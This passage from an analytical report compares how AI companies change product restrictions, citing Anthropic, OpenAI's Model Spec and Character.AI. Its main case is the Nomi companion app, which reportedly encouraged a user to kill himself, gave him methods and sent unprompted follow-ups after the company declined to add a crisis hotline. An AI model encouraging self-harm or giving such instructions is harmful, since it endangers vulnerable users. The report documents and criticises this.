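*D* can be substantial even for a company that made no permissive promise. Anthropic, for example, initially hid one of Fable 5's restrictions and agreed to make it visible after complaints. Known cases are a biased sample, though, because they exclude restrictions that were never discovered.

Secrecy also harms customers by hiding why a product has changed. A novelist whose chatbot stops writing violent scenes can't tell whether the cause is a new rule, a filter's mistake or a weaker model, and so can't appeal or choose another product sensibly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that published rules limit this problem by "requiring any change to be explicit", and help people judge whether surprising behaviour is a bug. The argument applies only to changes in the published rules. OpenAI notes that product features and monitoring also affect what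 users experience, and the Spec doesn't describe all of those.

### Refusing to tighten

Nomi, made by the small company Glimpse AI, lets people design AI companions and choose their personalities. Guo (2025) reports in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* that in late January 2025, Al Nowatzki's Nomi companion encouraged him to kill himself and gave explicit instructions. Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster who tests the limits of chatbots for his show, was not suicidal, but he worried about users who were.

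He asked the company to make its chatbots stop when a user mentioned suicide, or at least add a crisis hotline number to their replies. A support specialist answered that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts" and added that the company cared about the seriousness of suicide.

Glimpse AI objected to censoring the chatbot, as though the chatbot had opinions to protect, whereas a permissive promise normally concerns what customers may ask for. This fitted the marketing on the company's website, which described a Nomi as having "memory and a soul". Nowatzki replied that the bots had no thoughts or feelings and that there was nothing wrong with censoring them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in the Setzer case against Character.AI, told Guo that what Glimpse AI called censorship was an ordinary safety guardrail.

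A representative later gave Guo a more practical reason. Blocking certain words and refusing every sensitive conversation would have "severe consequences of their own", the representative wrote, so the company was teaching its AI to listen and to care about the user. This concern has some merit, because a lonely person who mentions suicide and gets an error message may feel rejected at a dangerous moment, and crude filters make many mistakes. But it doesn't justify refusing Nowatzki's minimum request, a hotline number, which would not have blocked any conversation.

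The representative also mentioned malicious users who try to get round the chatbot's "prosocial instincts". Nowatzki's first conversation partly supports this, because he had steered it into an absurd story in which his companion was already dead. When he tried again with a new companion on default settings, it suggested methods of suicide within six prompts. The next day he found two unprompted messages from it encouraging him. Other users had reported conversations about suicide on the company's chat server since at least 2023.

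Glimpse AI's customers gave it a commercial reason to resist restrictions. Its app, Nomi, had only 120,000 downloads, against 51 million for Character.AI, but users spent an average of 41 minutes a day on it and said its unfiltered conversations were better than competitors'. The company was also self-funded, so it had no outside investors to object, as OpenAI's did. Still, its motive is uncertain, because the word "censorship" came from one support email and the chief executive didn't answer Guo's detailed questions. The company may have believed that filters do harm, feared losing customers, or lacked the staff to build something better.

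The company first responded by restricting Nowatzki. A volunteer moderator removed his screenshots from the chat server because of their sensitive content, and he lost access to the chat for a week without explanation.

The problem continued. OECD's *AI Chatbot Nomi Sparks Harmful Incitement* (2025), an April entry in an AI incident monitor, records reports that Nomi gave graphic instructions for self-harm, sexual violence and terrorism. The AI Incident Database groups one of these reports with Guo's. It is unclear whether Glimpse AI has since changed Nomi's rules.

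A company that refuses to tighten avoids the reversal cost but leaves its users with the risk. It also weakens its defence in any later lawsuit, because once a customer has sent in screenshots and proposed a remedy, the company can hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

### The approaches compared

An approach counts as tested here only if researchers compared people who experienced or imagined it with people who did not.

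| Approach | Case | Evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw before launch | ChatGPT's adult mode | OpenAI did not reverse the decision, but nobody has measured users' reaction | No |
| State limits with the promise | OpenAI's Model Spec | Shelving adult mode did not contradict the Spec; experiments on honesty suggest that exceptions reduce trust | Not for AI products |
| Restrict only minors | Character.AI | Subscription revenue grew after the ban, along with marketing | No |
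| Give notice | GPT-4o's retirement | Users protested despite two weeks' warning | No |
| Give reasons | Character.AI's ban on minors | New information removed most of the penalty for presidents who broke a promise of restraint | Not for AI products |
| Pay refunds | Sony's settlement | Payments came too late to show any effect on anger | No |
| Restore the old version | Replika | An option to revert reduced mourning but did not remove it | Yes, with imagined updates |
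| Tighten without saying so | Anthropic's hidden restriction on Fable 5 | Complaints led the company to disclose it | No |
| Refuse to tighten | Nomi | Reports of dangerous answers continued, according to the OECD | No |
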